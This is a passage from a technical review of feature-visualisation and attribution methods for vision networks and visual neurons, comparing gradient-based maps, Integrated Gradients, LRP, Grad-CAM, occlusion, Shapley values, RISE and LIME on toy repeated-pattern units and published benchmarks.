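Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, less than the 85% the models had predicted. Most of these neurons came from a group that the models predicted to be highly invariant, though a random selection of well-predicted neurons gave similar results. Ding and colleagues also made control images that differed from the most exciting image in random directions but were closer to it than any of the varied images. These produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, so the neurons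 tolerated particular kinds of change rather than any small change.

Another comparison tested the two-part structure directly. In one set of images, texture crops filled the whole receptive field, as in Cadena and colleagues' shift-invariance measure. The other set kept one part of the most exciting image fixed and filled the rest with texture crops. To find the boundary between the fixed and variable parts, Ding and colleagues measured how much each pixel varied across the 20 images, then tried variable regions of several sizes. They kept the size that best balanced activation and diversity.

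| Images shown to the mice | Response, compared with the 20 varied images |
|---|---|
| Texture throughout the receptive field | 31% |
| Texture in one part, fixed pattern in the other | 86% |

A test with texture everywhere would therefore have made most of these neurons appear to have little tolerance for shifts. The same could happen with a network unit, so if a unit has a diverse set of images but a low shift-invariance ratio, the investigator should map where the images vary and slide the texture only within that region.

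Removing the content of the texture region from the most exciting image reduced the response to 33%, while removing the fixed pattern reduced it only to 74%. Filling the fixed region with random photographic patches lowered the response to 55%. The neurons clearly prefer a particular pattern there but do not strictly need it, since leaving the region blank reduces the response less than showing the wrong pattern.

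This structure would have been difficult to find by searching photographs. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops through the models, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the maximum predicted response. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops, and these crops varied less than the synthesised images did.

In 77% of neurons, the texture region preferred finer detail than the fixed region. Ding and colleagues compare this with the units in InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail meets coarse. The similarity is suggestive, but preferring different detail on each side doesn't show that a unit tolerates shifts on one side. An experimenter could easily test InceptionV1 for this by sliding the fine texture while holding the coarse side still.

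### Images that suppress a unit

A search for the lowest response can distinguish units that respond alike to an effective stimulus. One central element gives both the isolated-element unit and the pooling unit a response of 1. Before the ReLU, the isolated-element unit reaches its minimum of −2 when eight elements surround an empty centre, which shows that its inhibition comes from the surrounding elements. The pooling unit's minimum is 0, its response to a blank grid.

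In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) carried out such a search for neurons in monkey V1 and V4 and in mouse visual cortex. They trained networks to predict the neurons' responses, then used the networks to synthesise images and to rank photographs (1.2 million for the monkey neurons). All images for a neuron had the same overall contrast within its receptive field. Many neurons fired steadily when the animal saw a grey screen, so their activity could fall as well as rise.

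For these neurons, the most suppressive images had as much in common with one another as the most exciting ones did. One set of images might share a texture or a curved contour, while the other shared a different texture or combination of colours. Karantzas and colleagues call this dual-feature selectivity. Standard models of V1 cells don't explain it. The least effective images for a simulated simple cell were stripes of the preferred orientation at a different phase, and those for a simulated complex cell had no clear feature in common.

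To test whether a neuron's most and least exciting images both mattered for its responses to ordinary images, the researchers measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to each of these two sets. For V4 neurons that fired to many images, the two similarities together explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both sets. Replacing either set alone also made the predictions worse. For neurons that fired to only a few images, the least exciting images added almost nothing.

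Most of this evidence comes from the models. Karantzas and colleagues checked recorded responses to 75 test photographs in V1 and 150 in V4, and the photograph with the lowest predicted response usually reduced firing below its resting level. They did not show the animals the synthesised suppressive images. In a network, an investigator can immediately measure a unit's response to any image, including a synthesised one.

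The search has to use the unit's value before the ReLU, but later layers never receive that value when it is negative. To test whether the suppression affects the rest of the network, the experimenter can add the suppressive texture to an image that excites the unit and measure how much the response after the ReLU falls.

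## Attribution by gradients and backward passes

Attribution estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a unit's activation. The methods that need the least computation use the same backward pass as feature visualisation, but they draw the result as a map instead of using it to change the image.

### Output, layer and baseline

The investigator first chooses which number to explain. For a class, this is usually the logit, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their saliency maps. The probability is a riskier choice, and it also depends on the other classes' scores. With two classes, the gradient of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. At *p* = 0.99 the factor is about 0.01, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is most confident.

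Attribution for an internal feature can target either one unit or the whole channel. As in feature visualisation, targeting the whole channel can make a detector of isolated elements look selective for texture, because the map marks every element that activates any unit in the channel.

The shares can go to the pixels or to the activations of an earlier layer. Pixels give the finest detail, while a later layer gives a coarser map of more complex features.

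The third choice is the baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of whatever the investigator wants to explain. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an attribution needs a baseline because people blame a cause by imagining what would have happened without it. Given an image *x* and a baseline *x*′, an attribution is complete if its shares add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the change in the response. Completeness checks only the total, so it does not guarantee that each share is assigned to the right part of the input.

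### The plain gradient

The simplest map gives each pixel the value

|∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|

which is how fast the response changes as that pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues justify it by treating the network as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the image, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass is enough. A colour pixel has three gradients, and the rule for combining them varies. If they are 3, −1 and 0, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest size, 3, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which compares several attribution methods, adds the sizes to get 4. Both rules discard the sign, so a pixel that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that excites it.

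These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to produce bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had never been trained on object positions. They had to extend the marked areas to nearby pixels of similar colour, because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

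The gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can be zero even for the pixels that produced the response. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the response is 1 but the gradient is 0. A repeated pattern can easily cause this saturation. If *x* is a quarter of the number of pattern elements in the image, four elements are enough for the full response. With nine, the gradient is 0 at every element, so the map is blank.

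Too few elements can also produce a blank map. The invented summing unit responds with max(0, sum of nine inputs − 3). With one element, the sum is below the threshold of 3, so the gradient is 0 everywhere. With all nine, the response is 6 and the gradient is 1 at every position.

### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives

*x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

For a linear model, gradient times input is each coefficient times the value it applies to, and people usually debug such models by looking at these products. On the full grid, each element of the summing unit gets 1, for a total of 9, but the response is 6 because the unit has a bias of −3. Near any given image, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, and gradient times input leaves out the constant. Without biases, the method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the response.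 The isolated-element unit has no bias, and with elements in the centre and two neighbouring positions, its shares are 1, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to its response of 0.5.

The method also assigns zero attribution to any pixel whose value is zero. If black is coded as zero, a black stripe gets no attribution, even for a unit that responds only to black stripes.

SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the noisy look of gradient maps. It averages the gradient over *N* copies of the image with random noise added:

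(1/*N*) Σ ∂*f*(*x* + noise)/∂*x*ᵢ

*AGOP as Explanation* uses 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. In the summing unit, the noise in nine inputs adds up to a standard deviation of 0.45. On a full grid, this noise never brings the sum near the threshold, so SmoothGrad still gives 1 at every position. With three elements, the sum lies exactly on the threshold, and noise pushes it over in half the copies. SmoothGrad then gives 0.5 at all nine positions. The values at the six empty positions correctly suggest that adding an element at any of them would raise the output.

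With one element, noise of 0.15 almost never activates the unit, and the map stays blank. Noise of 1 activates it in about a quarter of the copies, so the map shows 0.25 everywhere. The result depends on the noise level, so investigators should report it. Pixel noise is also a fine texture, and a unit that responds to fine texture may respond to the noise itself.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

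Zeiler and Fergus produced their projections, such as those that highlighted grass, with a "deconvolutional network". The method sets every activation in a layer to zero except the one under study, then sends that value back down through the layers. At each pooling layer, it returns the value to the position that held the maximum during the forward pass. It then removes negative values and applies the filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches an ordinary gradient calculation except at the ReLU.

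Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, combines the two ReLU rules. Suppose a layer has four units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Gradient passes on | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
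| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gradient stops at units that were inactive for the image. Deconvolution instead stops negative signals, whether or not the unit was active, so the image affects the result only through the starting value and the recorded pooling positions. In a network without pooling, the projection would have the same pattern for every image. Springenberg and colleagues had replaced pooling with stride-two convolutions in their networks, so they needed a rule that also used the forward activations.

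Dropping negative signals hides inhibition. The isolated-element unit has a gradient of 1 for the centre input and −0.25 for each of the eight neighbours. If earlier units supply these inputs, guided backpropagation passes on only the 1. The map then does not show that neighbouring elements lower the response, which is what distinguishes this unit from one that responds to the centre alone. Neither method is complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues give examples in which each assigns nothing to an input that changes the output.

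### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For the summing unit on a full grid, with a baseline of zero, the nine inputs all equal α and their sum is 9α. The unit becomes active when this exceeds 3, at α = 1/3. The gradient is therefore 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest. Each element gets 2/3 and the total is 6, the same as the response.

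In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and recommend checking the total every time. The summing unit's shares add up to 6.3 with 20 equal steps and 6.12 with 50.

A unit that responds only to the whole pattern is harder to integrate. If its response is the product of the nine inputs, nearly all of the gradient is at the end of the path. Each input's correct share is 1/9, for a total of 1, but 20 steps give a total of about 1.24 and 50 give 1.09. The completeness check reveals this error, which more steps would fix.

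Any path from the baseline to the image gives complete shares, but the path affects the size of each share. Adding the nine elements one at a time gives nothing to the first three and 1 to each of the other six. The straight line gives all nine equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to inputs with the same role and the same values. Later researchers found counterexamples to some of their broader claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with other sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). One set includes both completeness and the requirement that an input with no effect on the function gets no share.

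*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) introduces a newer variant that replaces the straight line with a different path. This variant keeps completeness but may give up equal treatment. If it does, unequal shares among the elements of a repeated pattern could reflect the path rather than any difference between the elements.

### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a response near zero and no visible content, and use a black image for object recognition. Black is a poor choice for a unit that responds to dark elements. Suppose each position has a brightness from 0 to 1, and the unit responds with max(0, sum of (1 − brightness) − 3). If the image is a grid of nine elements with brightness 0, the response is 6, but the image is identical to the black baseline. Every share is therefore 0, and the shares are still complete because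 the image and the baseline give the same response. With a white baseline, each element gets 2/3.

Real images are rarely so extreme, but they still have a weaker form of the problem. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that pixels near the baseline value get almost no attribution, and suggests that no single baseline may suit every image. Uniform noise is one alternative, but it is a doubtful choice for a texture unit because it might activate the unit.

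A uniform grey baseline must also produce a low response. If every position of the original summing unit has a value of 0.5, the baseline response is 1.5, and Integrated Gradients attributes only the remaining 4.5, with 0.5 going to each element. A blurred copy of the image can have the same problem if it keeps enough of the pattern to activate the unit.

The colour of a "zero baseline" depends on how the program prepares the image. Many programs subtract the average colour of ImageNet before the first layer, so an input of zero is a medium grey. To get a black baseline, an investigator has to apply the same subtraction to a black image. Comparing maps from black, white and grey baselines, along with the unit's response to each baseline, takes little compute and shows how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

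### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the response itself and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. If unit *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, its basic rule gives input *i*

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the input's activation, *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight, and *z*ⱼ is the unit's value before the ReLU. Each input therefore gets a share in proportion to its contribution. When *z*ⱼ is close to zero, the fractions become huge, so most programs add a small stabiliser to the denominator.

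Other rules treat positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which develops new versions of LRP, describes a family of these rules that multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by β, with α − β = 1. (This α is unrelated to the path in Integrated Gradients.) With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule uses only positive contributions.

On the full grid, the nine elements contribute 1 each to the summing unit and the bias contributes −3, so the response is 6. The basic rule divides this response in proportion to all the contributions, so each element gets 1 and the bias gets −3. The positive-only rule divides it among the positive contributions, which total 9, so each element gets 2/3. With α = 2 and β = 1, each element gets 4/3 and the bias gets −6.

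| Method | Share of each element | Total for the elements | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 9 | In ReLU networks without biases |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2/3 | 6 | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 9 | Apart from biases and stabilisers |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 6 | Apart from biases and stabilisers |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 4/3 | 12 | Apart from biases and stabilisers |

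The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation don't divide up the response, so their values need not add up to it.

LRP's shares can also depend on details of the network that don't affect its output. Sundararajan and colleagues compared two small networks that give the same output for every input. One subtracts 1 from the first input before a ReLU, and the other subtracts it afterwards. For inputs of 3 and 1, both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The version of LRP they tested gave different shares for the two networks. This is a fault if the shares are meant to describe the function alone, but someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer may want them to reflect such details.

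### What the shares mean for a repeated pattern

The totals of 9 and 6 are both correct, but for different quantities. Adding nine elements to a blank grid raises the summing unit's value by 9 before the ReLU and by 6 after it. If the investigator explains the value before the ReLU, Integrated Gradients also gives each element 1. This also solves the problem of the single element, whose share becomes 1 instead of 0.

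An element's share can also differ from the effect of removing it. Removing one of the nine lowers the response from 6 to 5, but its share under Integrated Gradients is 2/3. The gradient of 1 equals the drop from each removal until only three elements remain, after which removing more has no effect.

No method in the table reveals the threshold from the full grid alone. A unit that has no threshold and multiplies the sum of its inputs by 2/3 also responds to the full grid with 6, and Integrated Gradients gives the same map of nine equal shares. But that unit responds to one element with 2/3, while the summing unit, because of its threshold, doesn't respond at all. A map of evenly marked stripes could therefore come from a unit that needs the repetition or from one that adds up independent evidence from each stripe. To tell them apart, the investigator has to compare maps for images with different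 numbers of elements. With four elements, each element's share under Integrated Gradients falls from 2/3 to 1/4 for the summing unit but stays at 2/3 for the other unit.

Attribution can mislead in the opposite way for the pooling unit, which responds to the strongest of its nine inputs. If one element is slightly brighter than the others, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes the entire response to it. The map looks like evidence for an isolated-element unit, although any of the other eight elements alone would have produced almost the same response.

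### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last, and combines its channels into one map. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the response with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

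In symbols, the map is

max(0, Σₖ α*ₖ* *A*ₖ)

where *A*ₖ is the activation map of channel *k* and α*ₖ* is its average gradient.

Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels. The stripe channel has an activation of 4 in both left-hand positions and 0 on the right, while the grass channel has 1 on the left and 3 on the right. For the class "zebra", their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The map is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on the left and −1.5 on the right, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Grad-CAM therefore correctly marks the striped side of the image.

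The map cannot show which stripes mattered, or whether their spacing did. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 pixels. Stripes 8 pixels apart repeat four times within one cell, and smoothly enlarging the map does not recover them. The evidence may also lie outside the marked cell, because each unit's receptive field is much wider than 32 pixels.

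The averaging in step 2 also loses information when a channel's gradients have opposite signs at different positions, because they cancel. For example, a unit like those in InceptionV1 might detect a boundary between fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right. Suppose it reads two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, with weights of 1 or −1. Fine texture excites it on the left and suppresses it on the right, and coarse texture does the reverse. At its preferred boundary, the fine channel is 4 at each left position and 0 on the right, and the coarse channel is 0 on the left and 2 at each right position. The response is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12. But each channel's gradients are 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so both averages are 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies activations by gradients position by position, gives 4 at each left position and 2 at each right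 position, which adds up to 12.

Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, which is often harmless for a class score. In ResNet-50, for example, the network averages each channel of the last layer before computing the scores, so the gradient is already the same at every position. But averaging can make the map wrong for a single internal unit. A unit in AlexNet's Conv4 depends on only a 3 × 3 window of each channel in Conv3, so its gradient is 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM turns those few gradients into one weight and applies it to the whole channel, so it can mark a pattern outside the unit's receptive field. Multiplying gradients by activations position by position, or discarding everything outside the window, avoids this error.

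An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its gradients are often erratic. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes several attempts to improve the weights. Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients combine, Integrated Grad-CAM averages them along a path, and Relevance-CAM uses relevance propagation to make the maps more stable in shallow layers. In tests on ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM outperformed Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in those layers. LIFT-CAM treats each channel's map as a feature and estimates its share of the response. All four still multiply whole channels by weights or work on a layer's grid, so none can recover detail finer than the layer represents.

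### Recent comparisons and current use

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are still the usual choices. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) calls Integrated Gradients widely used, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, applies both methods and two others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods, including these two, SmoothGrad and several that remove parts of the image, but not deconvolution or guided backpropagation.

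Eleven of the methods work on convolutional networks. The table gives some of Nishankar and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. The middle column shows the share of the map that falls inside the object's outline; a random map would score 0.18. The last column measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower values mean a steadier map.

| Method | Share inside the object | Sensitivity to small changes |
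|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | not reported | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.19 |

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but maps the variance of the gradients instead of their average. It ties with Grad-CAM for overlap with the object, but it would give a blank map for the summing unit on a full grid, because the gradient there is 1 in every copy. Overlap with an object is also a poor measure of attribution for a texture unit, because an accurate map scores badly if the unit responds to the grass behind a dog. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so inhibition counted as support.

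In a looser test, Grad-CAM's strongest point fell inside a box around the object in 98% of images, but a random point did so in about 61%, so such scores can make a method look better than it is. Averaged over eight networks, Integrated Gradients took 480 milliseconds per image, and most other gradient methods took 20 to 40. SmoothGrad was faster than the plain gradient, which is odd because it averages many gradients, so the smaller differences in speed are probably not meaningful.

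*Playing the Network Backward* recasts LRP as a game in which two players choose routes from the output back to the input. The game formulation adds a "temperature" that controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. After tuning, the new method placed slightly more of its attribution on the object than the best standard LRP rule in ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711), and clearly more in VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613). LRP did better on a test that removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much the score fell.

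Concentrating the relevance is risky when a pattern repeats. In the new method, each element's share is proportional to its contribution raised to the power of 1/temperature. If one of nine elements contributes twice as much as each of the others, it gets 20% of the relevance at a temperature of 1, 33% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.25. The map at 0.25 would look like evidence for a single element.

Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, applied Grad-CAM and five variants to a convolutional network that classifies images by how many near-identical bacterial colonies they contain. The network often confuses neighbouring counts, such as four and five. Judging by eye, they found that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped poorly with the colonies and that Eigen-CAM's maps fitted best. But Eigen-CAM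 maps the main pattern of variation among the channels without using any class score, so its map of an image is the same whichever count is being explained. It can show where the colonies are, but it can't explain the count. Zheng and colleagues concluded that none of the maps revealed a clear causal link between the colonies and the network's answer.

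## Attribution by removing parts of the image

An investigator can also measure what a patch of stripes contributes by covering it and running the network again. This needs no gradients, but it requires many runs of the network instead of one backward pass. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods of this kind and finds that three choices define each one: how to remove part of the input, which output to measure, and how to turn the measurements into a contribution for each part.

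### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer. The share of a patch *p* is the resulting drop:

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* covered)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activation and the class score. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class score depended most on a wheel. A map for a class therefore can't replace a map for a channel. When measuring a single unit, covering squares outside its receptive field should have no effect, which is a useful check on the program.

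Occluding an image *L* pixels wide with non-overlapping patches *w* pixels wide takes 1 + (*L*/*w*)² runs. For an image 224 pixels wide, that is 50 runs with 32-pixel patches and 785 with 8-pixel patches. Overlapping patches give a smoother map but take more runs. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions.

Small patches give a finer map but remove less evidence in each run. If stripes are 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch hides about four of them and an 8-pixel patch hides one. When the other stripes can make up for the missing one, the finer map may be blank.

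### One element at a time

The invented units show how this happens. The pooling unit outputs its largest input, so on a full grid of nine elements its response stays at 1 whichever element we remove. Occlusion therefore gives every element a share of 0, although together they produce the whole response. The summing unit adds its inputs and subtracts 3, so removing any one element lowers its response from 6 to 5. Each element gets a share of 1, and the shares add up to 9 even though the response is 6.

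*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as an estimate of a patch's Shapley value from a single combination, with everything else present, and states that the estimate is unbiased if the patch is independent of the rest of the image. The grid is a counterexample. Even if its nine elements occurred independently of one another, occlusion would be wrong for both units, because neither unit's response is a sum of separate effects.

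### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. It averages an element's effect over every order in which the elements could join a blank grid. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use this formula, for *M* elements:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

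The sum covers every set *S* of the other elements, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the elements of *S* come before *i*.

For a full grid, we can find the Shapley values without the formula. They are complete, so they add up to 1 for the pooling unit and 6 for the summing unit. Swapping two elements changes neither unit's output, so by symmetry all nine elements get equal shares, 1/9 each for the pooling unit and 2/3 each for the summing unit. Averaging over the orders in which elements can be added gives the same result. The pooling unit responds to whichever element comes first, and each element comes first in a ninth of the orders. The summing unit gains 1 from each element in the fourth to ninth places, and each element lands in one of those six places in two-thirds of the orders.

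Shapley values can also reveal inhibition that other methods miss. The isolated-element unit, which subtracts a quarter of each neighbour from the centre, gives 0 on the full grid and after we remove any one element. Occlusion therefore produces a blank map, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. But the centre adds 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 if it joins after zero, one, two or three neighbours, so its Shapley value is 2.5/9, or about 0.28. The values must sum to 0, so each neighbour gets about −0.035.

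Shapley values also correct the Integrated Gradients map for the pooling unit when one element is slightly brighter than the others. Integrated Gradients credits only that element. If the brightest element has a value of 1 and the other eight have 0.9, the Shapley values are 0.2 for the brightest and 0.1 for each of the others.

Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute as the number of image parts grows. Nine elements have 512 combinations, but 49 patches have about 560 trillion, so in practice investigators have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

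### Random masks

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides many patches at once. It works as follows:

1. Make a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, run the network and record the response.
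4. Repeat thousands of times. Each pixel's score is the average response, weighted by how visible the pixel was.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

If a mask hides each of the nine elements independently half the time, the summing unit's average response is 2.04 when a given element is visible. A blank spot in the background, which has no effect, scores 1.61, the average over all masks. A RISE map therefore has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For the pooling unit, each element scores 1 and the background scores 0.998, because only one mask in 512 hides all nine elements, on average. Sampling error would easily hide that gap, so RISE with these settings does hardly better than occlusion. Keeping each element only a tenth of the time would widen the gap by lowering the background score to 0.61, but most of each image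 would then be blank.

### Local surrogate models

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the network on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the response from which superpixels are present. The fit gives more weight to images closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is the share of the response attributed to it. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 runs.

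If all 512 combinations of the nine elements count equally, the fit gives each element 0.86 for the summing unit and 0.004 for the pooling unit. Giving more weight to nearly complete grids moves these shares closer to occlusion's 1 and 0. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of fit returns exact Shapley values with another set of weights, a method they call Kernel SHAP. It gives a combination of one or eight of the nine elements 35 times the weight of a combination of four or five. The nearly empty grids matter because they show that a single element is enough to activate the pooling unit.

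Superpixels can work poorly for repeated patterns. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise and clutter disrupt the division into superpixels, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. A texture that fills the image creates the same difficulty.

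### Removing groups

Shapley values lose some information about redundancy because they compress all the combinations into one number per element. On the full grid, they give the summing unit the same shares as the unit that multiplies its total by 2/3 and has no threshold, as Integrated Gradients does. Removing groups of increasing size distinguishes the two units.

| Elements removed | Summing unit | Unit without a threshold | Pooling unit |
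|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The summing unit stops responding when three elements are still in the image, which reveals its threshold. The pooling unit responds fully until the last element is removed, so removing only pairs or triples would not change its response. The elements of a real image differ, so the investigator should average the results over several random groups of each size. With nine elements, testing 20 groups of each size from one to eight takes 160 runs.

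Redundancy may also affect maps of photographs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) shows an image with several targets in which occlusion marked only one target and a modified version marked them all. But the modification was meant to reduce the effect of unnatural-looking images, so the first map may have missed targets because of that effect rather than redundancy.

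### What to put in the gap

A photograph partly covered by a grey or black square is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it erratically. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns that a fall in the score combines this effect with the effect of losing information.

The square can also introduce edges that the network responds to. The vertical-edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 gives 0 on a uniformly bright area. If we put a square of half that brightness there, the filter gives 1.5 at the square's right-hand edge. Covering the blank area raises the response, so that area gets a negative share. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a network might classify as a balloon. RISE's smooth masks avoid sharp edges. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features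 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an earlier variant of occlusion that fills the patch with random pixel values, but this has the same drawback for texture units as SmoothGrad's noise.

Replacing part of an image with a plain colour may not remove anything. The usual LIME program replaces each superpixel with its average colour (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026, *Inpainting Insights*). A superpixel that covers exactly one black stripe therefore stays black and gets an attribution of 0, while one that covers several black and white stripes turns grey and loses its pattern.

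What the test measures also depends on the fill. Filling a patch with a constant colour tests how the network responds when the patch contains that colour. Blurring tests whether the response depends on fine detail, since it preserves the average brightness and broad shapes. To remove a pattern, the blur has to be wide compared with the pattern's spacing. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels leaves less than 1% of the contrast of stripes 8 pixels apart, but about 73% for stripes 32 pixels apart. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blurring when they removed small regions, because a good classifier can often infer the missing content from the surroundings.

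Generative infilling uses a second network to fill the removed region with plausible content, which tests whether the response depends on the original content specifically. The second network can defeat this purpose by restoring what was removed. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, it rebuilt three rose hips from slivers of fruit at the edge of the mask. When the mask was widened to hide the slivers, the network painted background instead. Widening the mask would not work for a texture that continues well beyond it, because the most plausible filling is more texture.

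Covert and colleagues defend a related approach, which averages the response over the likely contents of the removed patch, given the rest of the image. They argue that only this way of removing features is consistent with the rules of probability. It works well for measuring how much information a patch adds. But in a regular pattern, eight elements may predict the ninth almost perfectly, so the ninth's share will be close to 0 for *any* unit, including one that depends on all nine. To find out which elements a unit depends on, it is better to fill the gap with the background between the elements, even if the result looks unnatural. With drawn stimuli, the investigator can leave the element out.

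### Measured differences

Lindl and colleagues compared three fills in LIME, using an InceptionV3 network and ImageNet photographs. The table gives each fill's best explanation score across the mask widths they tried.

| Fill | Distance from real photographs | Explanation score | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
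| Older infilling network (DeepFill) | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.72 | about 9 |
| Newer infilling network (LaMa) | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.85 | about 12 |

Lower is better in the first two columns of numbers. The older infilling network produced images less like real photographs than plain colour did, so infilling does not guarantee realism. An explanation scores well if it gives a small crop that the network still recognises, so a correct map of a texture that fills the image would score badly. The differences between fills are also small compared with the variation between photographs. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, eight colour fills failed to rank the plaster first, while the newer infilling method succeeded.

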